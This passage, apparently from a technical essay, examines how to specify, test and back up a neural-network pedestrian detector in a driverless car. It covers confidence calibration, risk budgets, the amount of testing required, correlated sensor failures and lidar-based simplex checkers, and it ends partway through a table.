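Reliable estimates of the network's own uncertainty would help with many of these weaknesses. If the detector reported high uncertainty about the space between the vans, the planning software could slow down or rely more on the radar. Willers and colleagues list reliable confidence information as one countermeasure for five of their nine concerns. But unreliable confidence is itself one of the nine, and it undermines this countermeasure for several of the others.

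The problem lies partly in how networks compute class scores. A common last step, called softmax, converts raw outputs z₁, z₂, … into scores that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function divides a total score of 1 among only the classes the developers chose. If these are "car" and "pedestrian", it must divide the score between them even when the image shows a loose horse. With two classes, a difference of 2 between the raw outputs gives the leading class a score of 0.88, and a difference of 10 gives it 0.99995. In networks built from ReLUs, the raw outputs can keep growing as the input moves away from the training data, so, as Willers and colleagues note, such a network can give a score near 1 to something unlike anything in that data. Developers can recalibrate the scores on test data, but Abrecht and colleagues warn that calibration degrades on unfamiliar data.

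Incomprehensibility interferes with the methods safety engineers use to find the causes of misses, though it causes none by itself. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start from an event such as "the car does not brake" and break it down into possible causes until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. They can't trace "the detector misses the pedestrian" to such parts inside the network, so they are left mostly with statistical tests of the network as a whole. Two networks can get the same overall score on these tests and still have quite different weaknesses. Willers and colleagues list only one countermeasure against incomprehensibility, methods that make the network partly interpretable, and they concede that these don't allow an analytical safety evaluation.

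### Threats during the drive

A car on the road can observe only its inputs, the network's behaviour and its other sensors' readings, so it cannot observe a gap in the network's training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts threats by the kind of input that arrives while the system runs. The table applies these categories to driving and adds signs that could in principle reveal each one.

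| Threat | Example on the road | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar data | The detector misses an ordinary pedestrian in daylight | A radar echo without a matching detection, or a tracked person who vanishes from one frame to the next |
| Novel object | A dog crosses the road, and the network has no class for dogs | A poor fit to every known class, or lidar points where the network reports open road |
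| Changed image conditions | Fog, low sun or a defective camera degrades the image | Measurements of contrast, brightness and noise, or a sensor self-test |
| Known object with new attributes | A network trained in summer meets people in winter coats, or a truck lies on its side | Features that stay the same, such as faces, or a sensor that measures distance |
| Deliberate manipulation | Someone alters a sign or a road surface so that the network misreads it | A contradiction with the map, another sensor or earlier frames |

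Errors on familiar data are the hardest to detect from the image, because the image contains nothing unusual. They are also frequent enough to matter. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, misclassified about 9% of the test images, even though these came from the same source as the training images. A check for unfamiliar inputs cannot be expected to catch such errors, and it may raise an alarm over a strange scene that the network handles correctly. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want to judge a monitor by whether it detects wrong outputs.

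The categories also affect what the car should do after an alarm. If fog degrades the camera image, software may be able to clean it up, or the car can rely more on its radar. A cleaner image does not help a network recognize a dog if it has no class for dogs, so the car has to respond safely to an object it cannot identify.

Ferreira and colleagues state that backup sensors cannot deal with known objects that have new attributes. This is plausible if the backup is a second camera whose network was also trained only on people in summer clothes, but it seems too strong for the example car. Lidar measures the distance to a winter coat much as it does to a T-shirt, and an overturned truck is still a large obstacle. The lidar may not identify the object, but the car can brake without classifying it.

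Manipulation differs from the other threats because someone may be trying to defeat the monitor as well as the perception network. Willers and colleagues consider changes to the surroundings more worrying than changes to pixel values inside the car, because the attacker needs no access to the vehicle and can affect every car that drives past. A second network can be trained to detect attacks, but an attacker may be able to fool it too.

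### Which weaknesses matter most

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rated five weaknesses of networks used for camera perception at Levels 3 and 4, which can help a development team with limited time decide which to tackle first. The five are lack of generalisation, robustness, efficiency, explainability and plausibility. An inefficient network needs so much computation that its output comes late. An implausible output defies common sense, such as a pedestrian floating in the air.

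Pavlitska and colleagues combined the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of ISO 26262, which produces the ASIL, with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) of ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. The TARA rates how much damage an attack would do and how feasible it is. They found the most critical weaknesses in generalisation and robustness, for which every threat scenario received a high risk level in the TARA. The scenarios for explainability and plausibility received a medium level, and those for efficiency a medium or low one. They judge implausible outputs to be a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem, since an attacker could provoke them.

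This ranking is expert judgement, as Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge. They assigned the risk levels without incident data and without having several other experts check them. Such ratings can vary considerably. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* that different experts rate the same hazard differently, and that one expert may rate it differently at another time. Manufacturers also have a financial interest in low ratings, because a higher ASIL makes development more expensive.

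Small disagreements between assessors can change the ASIL considerably. For classes from 1 upwards, the ASIL in the table that Khastgir and colleagues reproduce depends on the sum of the severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) classes. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. An assessor who rates an S3 hazard as E3 and C2 instead of E4 and C3 therefore arrives at B instead of D. In a workshop with international safety experts, Khastgir and colleagues found that written rules for severity and controllability reduced the variation in ratings, but they caution that vague rules could let it return. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on hazard analyses from industry, notes that earlier tools still leave the ratings to expert judgement.

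In the 2026 assessment, Pavlitska and colleagues rate implausible outputs as C2 because a driver might regain control. For the driverless example car, the rating would be C3, which normally raises the ASIL by one level.

The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) does not include an estimate of how often the network fails. Its exposure rating covers only how often the dangerous situation arises, so the HARA cannot show whether unfamiliar objects cause more missed pedestrians than fog does. A low rating also does not rule out safety risks. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) presents a driver-assistance system in which perception components create such risks despite being rated only QM (quality management), the level below the lowest safety integrity level.

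The ranking puts generalisation and robustness at the top, as most engineers would expect, and is a reasonable guide to where to look first. To measure how much each weakness contributes, developers would have to collect cases where the network missed a pedestrian from a large and varied test set, weight them by the danger each miss would create, and trace as many as possible to a triggering condition. They could trace misses to fog and darkness, which they can label in the images, but would struggle to name the cause of many others.

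## Setting safety requirements without a full specification

Developers who cannot name every cause of a missed pedestrian can still specify how often the detector may miss one, at what distance and for how long. A testable requirement needs numbers for distance, visibility, delay and error rate, most of which come from the car and the street rather than from the network. If the requirement is only "the detector shall detect pedestrians", a tester cannot say whether a detector passes when it loses a child behind a bollard, 80 metres away, in one frame out of 20.

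### The detection distance

The detector has to report the pedestrian while the car can still stop. If v is the speed, t the delay between the first frame with a detection and full braking, and a the deceleration, the detection distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The stopping distance of 19 metres calculated earlier assumed good braking at 8 m/s², but a requirement should also hold for worn tyres and a dusty street. With braking at 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the stopping distance from 50 km/h is 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres. The pedestrian between the vans becomes visible at 25 metres, which leaves 4.3 metres, or 0.31 seconds. The detector can therefore miss her in at most six frames instead of eight.

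Solving the same equation for a gives the deceleration needed after a late detection. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score missed objects this way, with extra terms for the object's own motion. If the detector first reports the pedestrian at 25 metres, the car must brake at 5.3 m/s². At 21 metres it must brake at 6.9 m/s², and at 16.6 metres at 10 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues take as the physical limit.

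On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 m/s², the required detection distance grows to 26 metres. The pedestrian is visible only from 25 metres, so even a perfect detector could not prevent the collision. At 40 km/h on the same wet road, 18 metres are enough. Engineers therefore cannot set the detector's requirement without also setting how fast the planning software may drive beside parked vans in the rain.

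### A contract for the detector

Engineers can write such dependencies down as a safety contract. It lists assumptions about a component's input and surroundings, and guarantees about its output that hold as long as the assumptions do. One component's guarantee can serve as another's assumption. For example, the camera's self-test guarantees a minimum contrast, the detector's contract includes that contrast as an assumption, and the planning software's contract includes the detector's guarantees as assumptions.

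A contract for the example car's detector could look like this, with illustrative values:

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption: car | Speed up to 50 km/h; road and tyres allow 7 m/s²; full braking follows within 0.5 s of the first frame with a detection |
| Assumption: image | 20 frames per second; camera passes its self-test; contrast above a measured limit |
| Assumption: person | Anyone the labelling guide counts as a pedestrian, including people who kneel or lie down; at least half the body visible; within 25 m and in the car's lane or less than 1 m from it |
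| Guarantee: time | At most six missed frames before the first report, then a report in at least four of every five frames |
| Guarantee: position | Error of at most 1 m in distance and 0.5 m to the side |
| Guarantee: misses | The detector breaks the guarantees above in at most one of 10 million encounters |
| Guarantee: phantoms | At most one phantom pedestrian per 1,000 hours that lasts long enough to cause hard braking |

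Without the last line, a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere in every frame could fulfil the contract.

The contract still leaves the definition of "pedestrian" to the labelling guide. It does not cover anyone with less than half their body visible, so another part of the safety concept has to protect them, for instance by requiring a lower speed near parked vans.

Testers also need rules for deciding when a detection counts as correct. Kaul and colleagues accept a detection if its centre lies within 2.0 metres of the labelled object's centre. They point out that an object reported 2.1 metres off therefore counts as missed, even though real planning software might cope with the error. The *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) adds that testers must decide whether one missed frame in the middle of a track counts as an error. It also warns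 that if testers date each detection back to the moment the camera took the image, the result leaves out the network's computing time. For the example car, a hidden delay of 0.2 seconds would use up four of the six frames.

### Why average precision misleads

Researchers usually rank detectors by average precision. Recall R is the share of real objects that the detector reports, and precision P is the share of its reports that are real. As testers lower the score threshold, recall tends to rise and precision to fall. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve:

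AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

A high average precision shows that a detector is good overall, but a safety engineer also needs to know which people it misses. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in the car's lane within 25 metres. Detector A misses 50 people, all on distant pavements, so its recall is 95%. Detector B misses only 30, so its recall is 97%, but those 30 include everyone in the lane. A car relying on Detector B would not brake for any of them. Average precision also combines results across all confidence thresholds, whereas the car uses only one.

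A simple remedy is to report recall separately for the people at risk. *Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) does this for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision. Detector B's recall for these objects is zero.

Another remedy is to weight each object by its criticality. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) derives a criticality score from an object's distance, whether its path crosses the car's, and the time to collision. Safety-weighted recall is the total criticality of the detected objects divided by that of all objects. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, this measure ranked nine detectors differently from the standard measures under many settings. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, used similar weights in training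 and reduced misses of critical pedestrians without worsening detection of other pedestrians.

These weights express how likely a collision is, but not how badly it would hurt. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply criticality by severity. For pedestrians they take severity from a statistical model of real accidents, in which the probability of death depends on the impact speed V in km/h and the pedestrian's age A:

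P(death) = 1 / (1 + exp(8.0941 − 0.0012·V² − 0.0525·A))

If the example car fails to detect the pedestrian for a full second, it hits her at about 40 km/h. At that speed, the formula gives a 1% probability of death if she is 30 years old and 12% if she is 80. A companion formula gives the probability of serious injury as 49% at age 30 and 80% at age 80.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their score on simulated accidents. In one, a car approaching a junction fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left that will hit it. Over 28 frames, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the car detects most of the other objects. The errors came from a statistical sensor model rather than a real network, so the example shows how the metrics differ but not how often real detectors produce such a case.

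The severity scale also has a questionable cutoff. It classes a collision as harmless to the pedestrian if the probability of serious injury is below 50%, so the collision with the 30-year-old, at 49%, counts as harmless. An engineer who wants to add up risk should use the probability itself.

Kaul and colleagues express errors in physical units instead of abstract weights. For a missed object, they record the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a phantom object, they add up the speed the car would have lost by braking for it. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, although the braking at any moment would have been moderate. In their tests, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they had set for critical errors.

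The remaining errors are not all dangerous. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical braking value were not in the test vehicle's path, and half of these were more than 20 metres to the side. The calculation ignores lanes, so it includes any vehicle that could physically reach the test vehicle. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their metrics for finding interesting failures, not for certifying a system. The metrics also require labelled data, so a vehicle cannot compute them while driving.

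### Remaining accuracy and remaining error

A wrong output does less harm if the network marks it as uncertain. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues measure this with two rates in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*. They call an output certain if its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.

- The remaining accuracy rate is the number of certain and correct outputs divided by the number of all outputs.
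- The remaining error rate is the number of certain but wrong outputs divided by the number of all outputs.

An acceptance criterion for the pedestrian detector might then require a remaining accuracy rate of 95%, with the residual errors spread equally over all scenarios. The equal spread matters because, if a tenth of all encounters happen at night and all the errors fall there, an overall error rate of 5% means that the detector fails in half of the night-time encounters.

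A remaining accuracy rate of 95% does not limit dangerous errors very well on its own, so a useful criterion limits the remaining error rate as well. Two networks could both reach 95% by giving 950 certain and correct outputs out of 1,000. If the first network's other outputs are 10 that are certain and wrong and 40 that are uncertain, its remaining error rate is 1%. If the second network's other 50 are all certain and wrong, its rate is 5%.

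Raising the threshold lowers the remaining error rate but also rejects some correct outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Henne and colleagues could reduce the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% by accepting a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. The network was then uncertain about 23% of the images. A car that started its fallback at that rate would be impractical.

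Henne and colleagues defined these rates for classifiers, which produce one output per image. A detector that misses a pedestrian produces no output for that pedestrian, and therefore no confidence score. To apply the rates to detection, engineers have to calculate them over labelled pedestrians and count each undetected one as a certain error.

### A risk budget

An error rate of 5%, or even 1%, sounds far too high for a car without a driver. A risk budget shows what rate would be acceptable, by working back from a limit on collisions to a limit on misses. The following figures are invented:

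1. Society accepts at most 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour that result from missed pedestrians.
2. The car has 10 relevant encounters per hour, in which it would hit someone if it did not react. This gives at most 10⁻⁸ / 10 = 10⁻⁹ collisions per encounter.
3. Radar, lidar and the other layers of the safety concept catch 99% of the detector's misses, so one miss in 100 leads to a collision.
4. The detector may therefore miss at most 10⁻⁹ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ pedestrians per encounter, or one in 10 million.

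A "miss" here means a whole encounter in which the detector reports the person too late or never, not a single frame.

According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), matching the average human driver in Germany means fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour. The budget's limit is a thousand times lower, but it covers only one cause of one type of accident, and society may well demand more safety from a machine than from an average driver.

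The third step is the weakest because a common cause such as heavy rain can make the camera and the other layers fail together. If the layers catch only 90% of the misses, the detector's allowed miss rate falls to one in 100 million.

### How much testing the budget requires

Testers assume that the detector is worse than allowed and look for data that justify rejecting this assumption. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets up such a test for an emergency braking system, using an example from ISO 21448. It derives the limit by dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions and tightening the result with a safety factor. It then tests whether the system's rate of unintended braking stays below this limit. This is cautious because not every unintended braking causes a collision.

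For the pedestrian detector, suppose the true probability of a miss is p per encounter. The probability of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when p is at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

With p = 10⁻⁷, testers need 3 × 10⁷ encounters without a miss. At 10 encounters per hour, that is 3 million hours, or about 340 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 100 cars would need nearly three and a half years. If one miss occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁷ encounters. After the developers retrain the network, the old results no longer apply directly, because the new version may miss different people.

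The budget reduces testing time only if testers can provoke detector misses artificially, for example by deleting the detector's output, and can argue that these misses resemble real ones. Testing the complete car against 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour would take 300 million hours. Testing the detector against its own target would take a hundredth of that, but the 99% in the third step also needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the other layers catch 99% of misses, testers need 299 independent misses, all of them caught. A detector that just meets its target misses one pedestrian per million hours, so collecting 299 real misses would take about 300 million hours, the same as testing the complete car.

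Testers must also know about every miss, which means labelling all 30 million encounters. A reference sensor or human labeller that overlooks one person in 10,000 has an error rate 1,000 times the rate being tested, which is one in 10 million.

### Why frames do not multiply

A camera at 20 frames per second records 72,000 frames in an hour, so testers could collect 3 × 10⁷ frames in about 417 hours. Developers could also argue that the car needs to detect a pedestrian in only one of several successive frames. If misses are independent between frames, a detector that misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames misses her in five successive frames with a probability of 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵.

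They usually aren't, because a cause such as the dark coat lasts from one frame to the next. If every miss has such a cause, the probability of five misses is close to 10%. The truth lies somewhere between, and it depends on how often one miss follows another:

| Probability that the frame after a miss is also a miss | Probability of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent frames) | 0.001% |
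| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 10% |

The detector misses 10% of frames in every row of this table, so testers who publish only that figure leave out the differences between the rows, which matter most for the pedestrian's safety.

In recorded drives, detectors sometimes miss an object for many seconds. Kaul and colleagues describe a lidar-camera detector that missed a car directly ahead for 38 frames, or 19 seconds at the two labelled frames per second in nuScenes. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that more frequent detection prevented collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect.

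A tracker helps to bridge gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more missed frames lead to a crash. But a tracker can only keep track of an object that the detector has already found. A pedestrian who steps out from between two vans has no track yet, so the first few frames in which she appears are the most dangerous.

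This is why the contract limits consecutive missed frames rather than the average. *The missing link* (2021) builds the same distinction into a safety argument. The hazard depends on a sequence of errors, but the network processes single frames, so the argument needs a "linking expression", a formula that uses the probabilities of error patterns in frames to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence. The formula may vary with conditions, because rain, for example, can disturb many frames in a row. Multiplying frame error rates is valid only if the errors are independent, which developers would have to demonstrate first.

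Encounters can also be correlated. Testers learn less from a hundred passes through the same street, with the same wall behind the pedestrians, than from a hundred passes through different streets, so the 3 × 10⁷ figure is a minimum.

### What simulation and statistics can add

Engineers can shorten the test by choosing difficult scenes. Suppose they know that all the detector's misses happen in a certain group of scenes, such as dark coats in front of dark vans at dusk, and that these make up one in 10,000 encounters. The detector can then miss one person in 1,000 within this group and still meet the overall limit of 10⁻⁷. About 3,000 staged or simulated encounters from this group without a miss would be enough to show that the detector meets the limit, instead of 30 million.

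The calculation is sound, but it relies on a very strong assumption. The engineers must know how common these scenes are and show that the other 9,999 encounters in 10,000 contribute almost nothing, which is hard to believe given the long tail of rare scenes. Simulated images add to the doubt because a network may react differently to a rendered coat than to a real one.

Simulation is more convincing for testing the rest of the car than for testing the detector. Engineers can leave out the images and give the planning software true object positions with realistic errors added, including objects missed for long periods. They can then simulate millions of encounters to find which error patterns lead to a collision. They can use the results to set the requirement on the detector, but not to determine whether the detector meets it.

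Popov and colleagues replace the simulated drive with a probabilistic model. Their modelled car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at a junction, whether it is driving fast or slowly, and whether it is braking for a hazard. In a braking state, the perception system may detect the hazard on time, late or not at all. Most of the rates of change between states come from recorded traffic. They assume that the system initially overlooks a hazard with a probability of 10⁻³, which they call very optimistic, and that planning is perfect whenever detection is on time. Under these assumptions, the probability of a serious accident was about 10⁻³ after 9,100 hours of driving.

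That is roughly 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per hour from a detector 10,000 times worse than the one in the budget. The difference arises because the model covers only collisions between cars and because, in this experiment, the perception system eventually detects every overlooked hazard, after 0.8 seconds on average in fast driving between junctions. A driver behind a braking car can often spare 0.8 seconds, but the example car has only 0.31. The model's more transferable use is to show which inputs matter. Popov and colleagues used it this way and found that planning errors could outweigh perception errors, although they had to guess some of the rates.

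In *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, Fränzle proposes combining statistical guarantees about the network with the structure of the system and physical constraints. For instance, a pedestrian cannot jump ten metres between two frames, so the analysis can exclude such sequences. This reduces what has to be shown statistically, but the approach still needs a measured error rate for the network, per encounter rather than per frame.

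### Numerical targets or qualitative argument

Engineers disagree about how useful such numbers are. ISO 26262 prescribes development methods for software instead of setting a failure rate, on the view that nobody can measure very low rates in advance. Supporters of this approach can point to the budget above. Two of the four steps behind its precise-looking result depend on guesses, and the test that would confirm it takes centuries. A team may also treat the number as the goal and neglect weaknesses it does not reflect.

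Nobody knows how much safety a developer gains by relying on methods alone. For example, no one has established how the amount of training data from rainy nights relates to the rate of collisions. A developer can do everything reasonably practicable and still end up with a detector that overlooks one pedestrian in 200. Without a limit, the developer never has to admit that the technology is not good enough for the task.

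Many safety engineers therefore want both a fixed upper limit on risk and a duty to reduce the risk further wherever the cost is reasonable. This seems right, provided that nobody presents the budget as a measurement. The budget is most useful when engineers start from the miss rate that testing can support and work out what the other layers must achieve. A manufacturer could realistically test 30,000 independent encounters, or about 3,000 hours of driving. If the detector misses nobody, that supports a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁴. The other layers would then have to catch 99.999% of the misses, instead of 99%, to stay within 10⁻⁹ collisions per encounter.

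## Redundancy and fallback around an unexplained network

To stay within the risk budget, the rest of the car has to catch nearly all of the detector's misses. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, points out in *Playing it safe with machine learning* that a network made more robust or easier to interpret still needs a safe architecture around it. Engineers can choose from several architectures and combine them in one car.

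| Architecture | How it works | What engineers must trust | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse channels with voting | Several sensors and networks look for pedestrians, and a rule combines their reports | The channels rarely fail together, and the software matches their reports correctly | A pedestrian whom too many channels miss at once |
| Checker | A simpler program tests the network's output or the planned path and raises an alarm | The checker, its sensor and the response to the alarm | Any error the checker does not test for |
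| Simplex | A checker hands control to a simple, verified controller | The checker, the switch and the backup controller | A hazard that the checker finds too late or not at all |
| Safety envelope | Rules limit speed and distance so that the car can always stop in time | Measured distances and speeds, and assumptions about brakes and other people | A person who appears closer, or moves faster, than the rules assume |

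### Combining several detectors

Suppose the example car has a camera network and a lidar network, and each misses the pedestrian in one of 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent and the car brakes when either network reports someone, it overlooks one pedestrian in a million, but it also brakes for every false detection by either network. If it brakes only when both agree, it rarely brakes for false detections, but misses roughly double to one in 500. Adding a radar network allows a majority vote. The car then overlooks about three pedestrians in a million and brakes for a false detection only when two networks report one in the same place.

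A voter for pedestrian detections has to match objects before it can compare them, whereas a voter for brake pressures only has to check whether two numbers are close. If two of three networks detect a pedestrian, but the camera network places her 1.2 metres to the left of where the lidar network does, the software must decide whether they detected one person or two. If it decides on two, neither detection has a majority, and the car drives on even though two networks found her.

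Engineers can also run several networks on the same camera image. Ferreira and colleagues note that such an ensemble should have enough good, independent members, and that designers can vary either their structure or what each one learns to recognise. However, every additional network needs computing time, and because they all receive the same image, they will all miss a pedestrian washed out by low sun.

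### When both channels miss the same person

The figure of one in a million depends on independence. Let p be each channel's miss rate and β the share of its misses with a cause that also defeats the other channel. Then

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0, this gives a joint miss rate of 10⁻⁶. With β = 5%, it gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 50 times higher, and nearly all the joint misses come from shared causes. Adding a third channel subject to the same causes would not reduce the 5 × 10⁻⁵ term. Cutting each channel's miss rate tenfold would cut the joint rate only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels were independent.

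The risk budget in the previous section allowed 10⁻⁹ collisions per encounter. Two independent channels that each miss one pedestrian in 100,000 would meet it, because the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is 10⁻¹⁰. If the channels are not independent, they meet the budget only if at most about one in 11,000 of each channel's misses has a cause shared with the other.

To estimate β, engineers can collect cases in which the camera network missed a pedestrian and count how often the lidar network missed the same pedestrian. If the lidar network missed five out of 100, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%. To support a β of one in 11,000, they would need about 33,000 independent camera misses, with the lidar network detecting the pedestrian every time.

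Experiments give little reason to assume that β is small. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examines networks that classify three-dimensional handwritten digits. The networks viewed the digits from different directions, to represent different sensors. The study concludes that independence cannot be assumed, even when networks receive different data. According to the study, this result does not carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar, so a manufacturer has to measure the correlation on its own sensors.

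Some shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), fusion software often implicitly assumes that sensors degrade independently. That assumption is reasonable for direct sunlight, which blinds a camera but does not affect radar. It can fail when a software fault freezes or delays data before fusion, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or displaced sensor. The effects of that combination can look like ordinary clutter, so the fusion software may accept them as real.

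Training can create another shared cause of failure. If annotators labelled the camera and lidar data using the same guide, and that guide omitted kneeling people, both networks may miss a kneeling person even though their sensors work on different physical principles.

### Splitting an ASIL

ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers share a safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop one or both to a lower level. For instance, they can split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, or assign ASIL D to one element and QM to the other. The split into D and QM suits a perception network, because the network can stay at QM while engineers develop a small checker to ASIL D.

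When a safety requirement is split between two elements, they must be sufficiently independent. This means that no single cause may make both fail, and a fault in one must not spread to the other. Two copies of the same network do not meet this condition because both miss the same people. A camera network and a lidar checker are more independent, unless they share a power supply, a clock or a computer that can freeze.

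Decomposition also does not establish the miss rate, because two fault-free networks can still both miss the kneeling person. Engineers therefore need to examine whether the networks are independent in their functional insufficiencies as well as in their faults.

Each element must also be able to meet the original requirement alone. If the network is at QM, the checker must be able to prevent the collision by itself.

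### Whether a simple checker can detect a pedestrian

Checking an unexplained network seems impossible at first, because a checker that recognised pedestrians would have to be another neural network, which could not be formally explained either. Ferreira and colleagues raise a related difficulty with simple distance sensors. A laser signal does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything it sensed would be too cautious to be useful.

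A car can avoid hitting a person without recognising one, because it only has to detect that something occupies the space ahead. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) express this mathematically in *Perception Simplex*. A path is free of collisions if it stays outside the union of all obstacles, and that union does not depend on what kind of obstacles they are. The paper also cites the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle's perception system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the pedestrian's presence.

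Their design adapts simplex, an architecture from control engineering, to perception. Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, controls the car and uses neural networks to detect objects. A separate program searches lidar data for anything that rises from the ground. If it finds an obstacle that Apollo's detections do not cover, and the car could hit it before stopping, the car brakes.

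The lidar program is simple enough to analyse. A lidar has a stack of lasers that point at different angles. In each direction, the program works upwards from the lowest laser and computes the slope from one measured point to the next. On a flat road the slope is 0°, and on an upright surface it is 90°. The program marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10°.

If two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the program is certain to detect it. Let α be the slope from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle. The slope changes from 0° to α, and then from α to 90°. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues extend the proof to sloping ground, tilted obstacles and measurement noise, but nobody has a comparable proof for a camera network.

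Waymo has published recordings from a 64-beam lidar mounted 2.2 metres above the ground. If the beams were evenly spaced, about twelve would hit a standing adult at 25 metres, but only about two would hit a person lying down at that distance, which is just enough for the proof.

Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and found no real misses, attributing 153 to labels that were too large or misplaced and ten to one vehicle that the program had split into parts.

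The result is encouraging, but the people who judged the doubtful cases had also designed the checker. Many of the 7,565 obstacles were the same object in successive frames. Even if all had been independent, they would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

The proof also yields a speed limit. If the program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance D, the brakes provide a deceleration a and the delay is L, the car can stop in time at any speed up to

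v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulated set-up of Bansal and colleagues, the limit was 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. They drove the simulated car towards a stationary vehicle that was missing from Apollo's output. Below the limit, the car did as well as one that braked from the start of the run, but above it there were more collisions. The calculation used a delay of 10 milliseconds, although the longest run times they measured for the safety programs add up to 48 milliseconds. Using the longer delay lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s.

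Lidar performs much worse in bad weather. By one rule of thumb, haze reduces its range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A 75-metre range would shrink to 7.5 metres in haze, limiting the example car to 26 km/h, and to 75 centimetres in dense fog, limiting it to walking pace.

The occupied-space reply is therefore convincing for a stationary object in the car's path on a clear day. It is weaker for the pedestrian between the vans, because the guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) still describes crossing road users as an open problem. The lidar will measure the pedestrian once she is visible, and braking will help, but nobody has proved that it will be enough to avoid hitting her.

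A checker that doesn't classify objects is also less able to predict how they will move. The lidar program registers both a pedestrian watching the road from the kerb and a litter bin as occupied space beside the lane, so it can't account for the chance that the pedestrian will step out. Engineers can make it slow the car for both or for neither.

### The cost of unnecessary braking

A car whose checker slows it for everything is safe but hard to use. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues placed an obstacle in the lane next to the car's and made the driving network ignore it. The network alone completed all ten simulated runs. With the lidar checker added, the car completed only one, because the checker treated the obstacle as a threat and stopped the car.

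They then let the checker use the network's lane markings. For an obstacle in the next lane, the car now released the accelerator instead of braking hard, and it completed seven of ten runs. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car collided every time with the network alone, and both versions of the checker prevented every collision.

Safety engineers normally don't let a checker use unverified output. Bansal and colleagues argue that it may use lane markings because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. But both use the same sensors, and in this experiment the same network did both. Low sun on a wet road could make the network miss the pedestrian and misplace the lane in the same frame. The checker might then locate her in the next lane.

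The paper's fault model shows how much this could matter when both lane and obstacle detection have failed. In the model, f₁ is the probability that the lane error alone causes danger, f₂ that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ that the lane error misleads the checker. The table uses invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, respectively.

| Design | Probability of danger when both have failed | With these values |
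|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 91% |
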